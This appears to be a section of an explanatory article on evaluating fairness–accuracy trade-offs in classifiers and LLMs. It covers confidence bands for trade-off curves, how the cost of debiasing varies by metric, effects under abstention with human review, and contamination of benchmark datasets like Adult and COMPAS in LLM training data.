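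Choosing a curve's points by their test results makes fairness, as well as accuracy, look better than it is. If 20 settings all have a true gap of 5 points and their measured gaps have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.18 points, the smallest measured gap will average about 1 point. In practice the settings share a test set, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller.

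### A confidence band for the whole curve

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, showed that sampling error can mislead comparisons of trade-off curves. They evaluated the same trained model on two test samples from COMPAS, and one curve looked clearly worse than the other between accuracies of 62% and 66%.

Their remedy is a band that should contain the best possible curve for a given dataset and type of model. They first train one network that takes λ as an input, so it can produce the whole curve without retraining. They then measure its accuracy and gap at each λ on separate calibration data, and put limits on both. One way to do this is Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any sample size. With n examples and confidence 1 − α, the margin for accuracy is

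√(ln(2/α) / (2n))

With 2,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the bound on sampling error is 3.0 points. The usual normal approximation gives about 1.3 points for a classifier with 89.75% accuracy, but it is reliable only for large samples.

These limits give the upper edge of the band. Suppose that, after allowing for sampling error, one setting is at least 86% accurate and has a gap of at most 12 points. The smallest achievable gap at 86% accuracy then can't exceed 12 points, because this setting already does at least that well. This holds even if the network is poorly trained, though the band will then be wider than necessary.

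The lower edge is less certain because a better classifier may exist that nobody has trained. Taufiq and colleagues trained two further networks separately. If either beat the curve, they lowered the edge by the largest difference. This is a reasonable check, but training two networks isn't enough to establish how good the best possible classifier would be.

They tested debiasing methods on Adult, COMPAS, photographs of celebrities and toxic comments, with three fairness measures. A point above the band has a larger fairness gap than sampling error is likely to explain. The share of points above the band was 45% for adversarial training, 35% for a post-processing method and 21% for exponentiated gradient reduction, but only 3% for a penalty that used smoothed estimates of the score distributions.

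The 95% guarantee applies to one point at a time, so the true curve may leave the band somewhere more than 5% of the time. The method also requires enough data to set some aside for calibration. With little data, the band may be too wide to tell good methods from bad ones.

### The cost depends on the performance measure

The group-specific thresholds that achieved demographic parity in the toxicity example reduced accuracy by about two points. Other measures applied to the same decisions give quite different costs:

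| Measure | Unmitigated | Parity thresholds | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the original scores | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 |
| Accuracy | 89.75% | 87.8% | −1.95 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 87.0% | 84.3% | −2.7 |
| Macro-F1 | 84.3% | 80.0% | −4.4 |
| Macro-recall | 85.2% | 78.6% | −6.6 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for toxic and harmless comments. Macro-recall is the average of two shares, the share of toxic comments and the share of harmless comments that the classifier labels correctly. Both metrics give the two classes equal weight, although only 20% of the comments are toxic. They fall further than accuracy because the thresholds make the classifier miss 57 more toxic comments while wrongly flagging 18 fewer harmless ones. The AUC does not reflect the change, as in Garg and colleagues' experiment.

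A classifier can have high accuracy and still be almost useless when one class is much more common. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, ordinary fine-tuning made GPT-4o-mini 87.1% accurate on Adult, with a parity gap of 16.8 points between the sexes. One method of debiasing the training data reduced the gap to 1.7 points and accuracy to 78.7%. But macro-F1 fell from 81.4% to 56.8%, because the model had become little better than one that predicts a low income for everyone.

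Debiasing can also lower performance on one measure while raising it on another. On the credit card data with sex as the protected attribute, reject option classification, which changes decisions near the threshold, reduced accuracy from 81.3% to 78.7% but raised macro-F1 from 64.8% to 68.9%. It correctly identified more of the rarer class but made more errors overall.

Chen and colleagues compared 17 debiasing methods and found that accuracy fell significantly in 66% of the combinations of method, task and model. The share was lower for the other ten performance measures, with a minimum of 42%. One version of reject option classification ranked second at preserving macro-recall but eleventh at preserving accuracy.

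Worst-group accuracy matters if a developer wants to avoid making any group worse off, but the lowest of several noisy accuracies tends to be too low, just as the largest gap tends to be too high. The figure should therefore come with an uncertainty interval and the group's size.

### When the model may abstain

Many systems send uncertain cases to a person, so their performance depends on whether the model is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. Suppose two classifiers are both 90% accurate, each making 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and each passes its 100 least certain decisions to a moderator. If those include 60 of the first classifier's errors but only 30 of the second's, the error rates on the remaining 900 decisions are 4.4% and 7.8%.

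Kuzmin and colleagues measured this with the area under the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of cases the model decides itself. A smaller area is better. They fine-tuned BERT on the nine most common occupations in Bias in Bios. Two debiasing methods, resampling the training data and penalizing differences in loss between women and men, reduced accuracy by 0.9% and 1.5% in relative terms and increased the area by more than 25% and 34%, respectively.

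Those percentages exaggerate the contrast, because the first pair describes correct decisions and the second describes errors. With accuracy near 90%, the first pair corresponds to roughly 8% and 13% more errors. Debiasing still harmed performance with abstention considerably more than it harmed accuracy. However, reweighting the examples to balance occupation and gender improved fairness without enlarging the area. Several other methods also avoided the damage on test data where women and men were equally common in each occupation.

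Abstention can also change which method is fairest. Kuzmin and colleagues simulated human review by replacing the least certain predictions with the true labels. Without review, the penalty method was about as fair as the other debiasing methods, but when simulated review covered more than 15% of cases, it was less fair than the model with no debiasing. A developer who plans to use human review should measure accuracy and fairness at the share of cases reviewers will handle.

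### Test data the LLM may have seen

Adult and COMPAS have been public for years, so an LLM may have been trained on them. If it has memorized some of the answers, its accuracy on those datasets will be higher than on new people. Debiasing could then appear to reduce accuracy more than it would for new people if it also disrupts recall, for example by rewording the records. Editing a memorized record might also change the prediction for reasons unrelated to the person's group.

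In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the first rows of the Adult dataset and asked for the next ones. Both models could reproduce them word for word, but neither could do so from a random place in the file. The researchers then renamed the columns, rounded the numbers and removed the dataset's name from the prompt. Accuracy on Adult fell from 78% to 75% for GPT-3.5 and from 81% to 79% for GPT-4, with standard errors of about one point. Accuracy hardly changed on a newer income dataset from a 2022 survey. The drops on Adult are small, but many reported accuracy losses from debiasing are no larger.

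Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) used a more sensitive test in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*. They hid some of the values in a row and asked the model to choose the right ones from five options, or showed it five complete rows and asked which was real. They found signs of prior exposure to Adult in all six models in their summary, and to the credit card data in five. These two datasets supply four of the six tasks in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*. The LLMs still lost there, although exposure would probably have helped them.

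Silvestri and colleagues counted any result significantly better than random guessing as contamination. A model can sometimes achieve this from general knowledge, such as that a husband is usually male, so such a result is weaker evidence of contamination than reproducing rows word for word. They did not measure how much exposure raised accuracy on the prediction task.

Neither study tested COMPAS, so they provide no direct evidence that models were exposed to it in training. Exposure is plausible, though, because the file has been on GitHub since 2016. A developer can reduce this risk by testing on private data or on records that became public only after the model's training ended.
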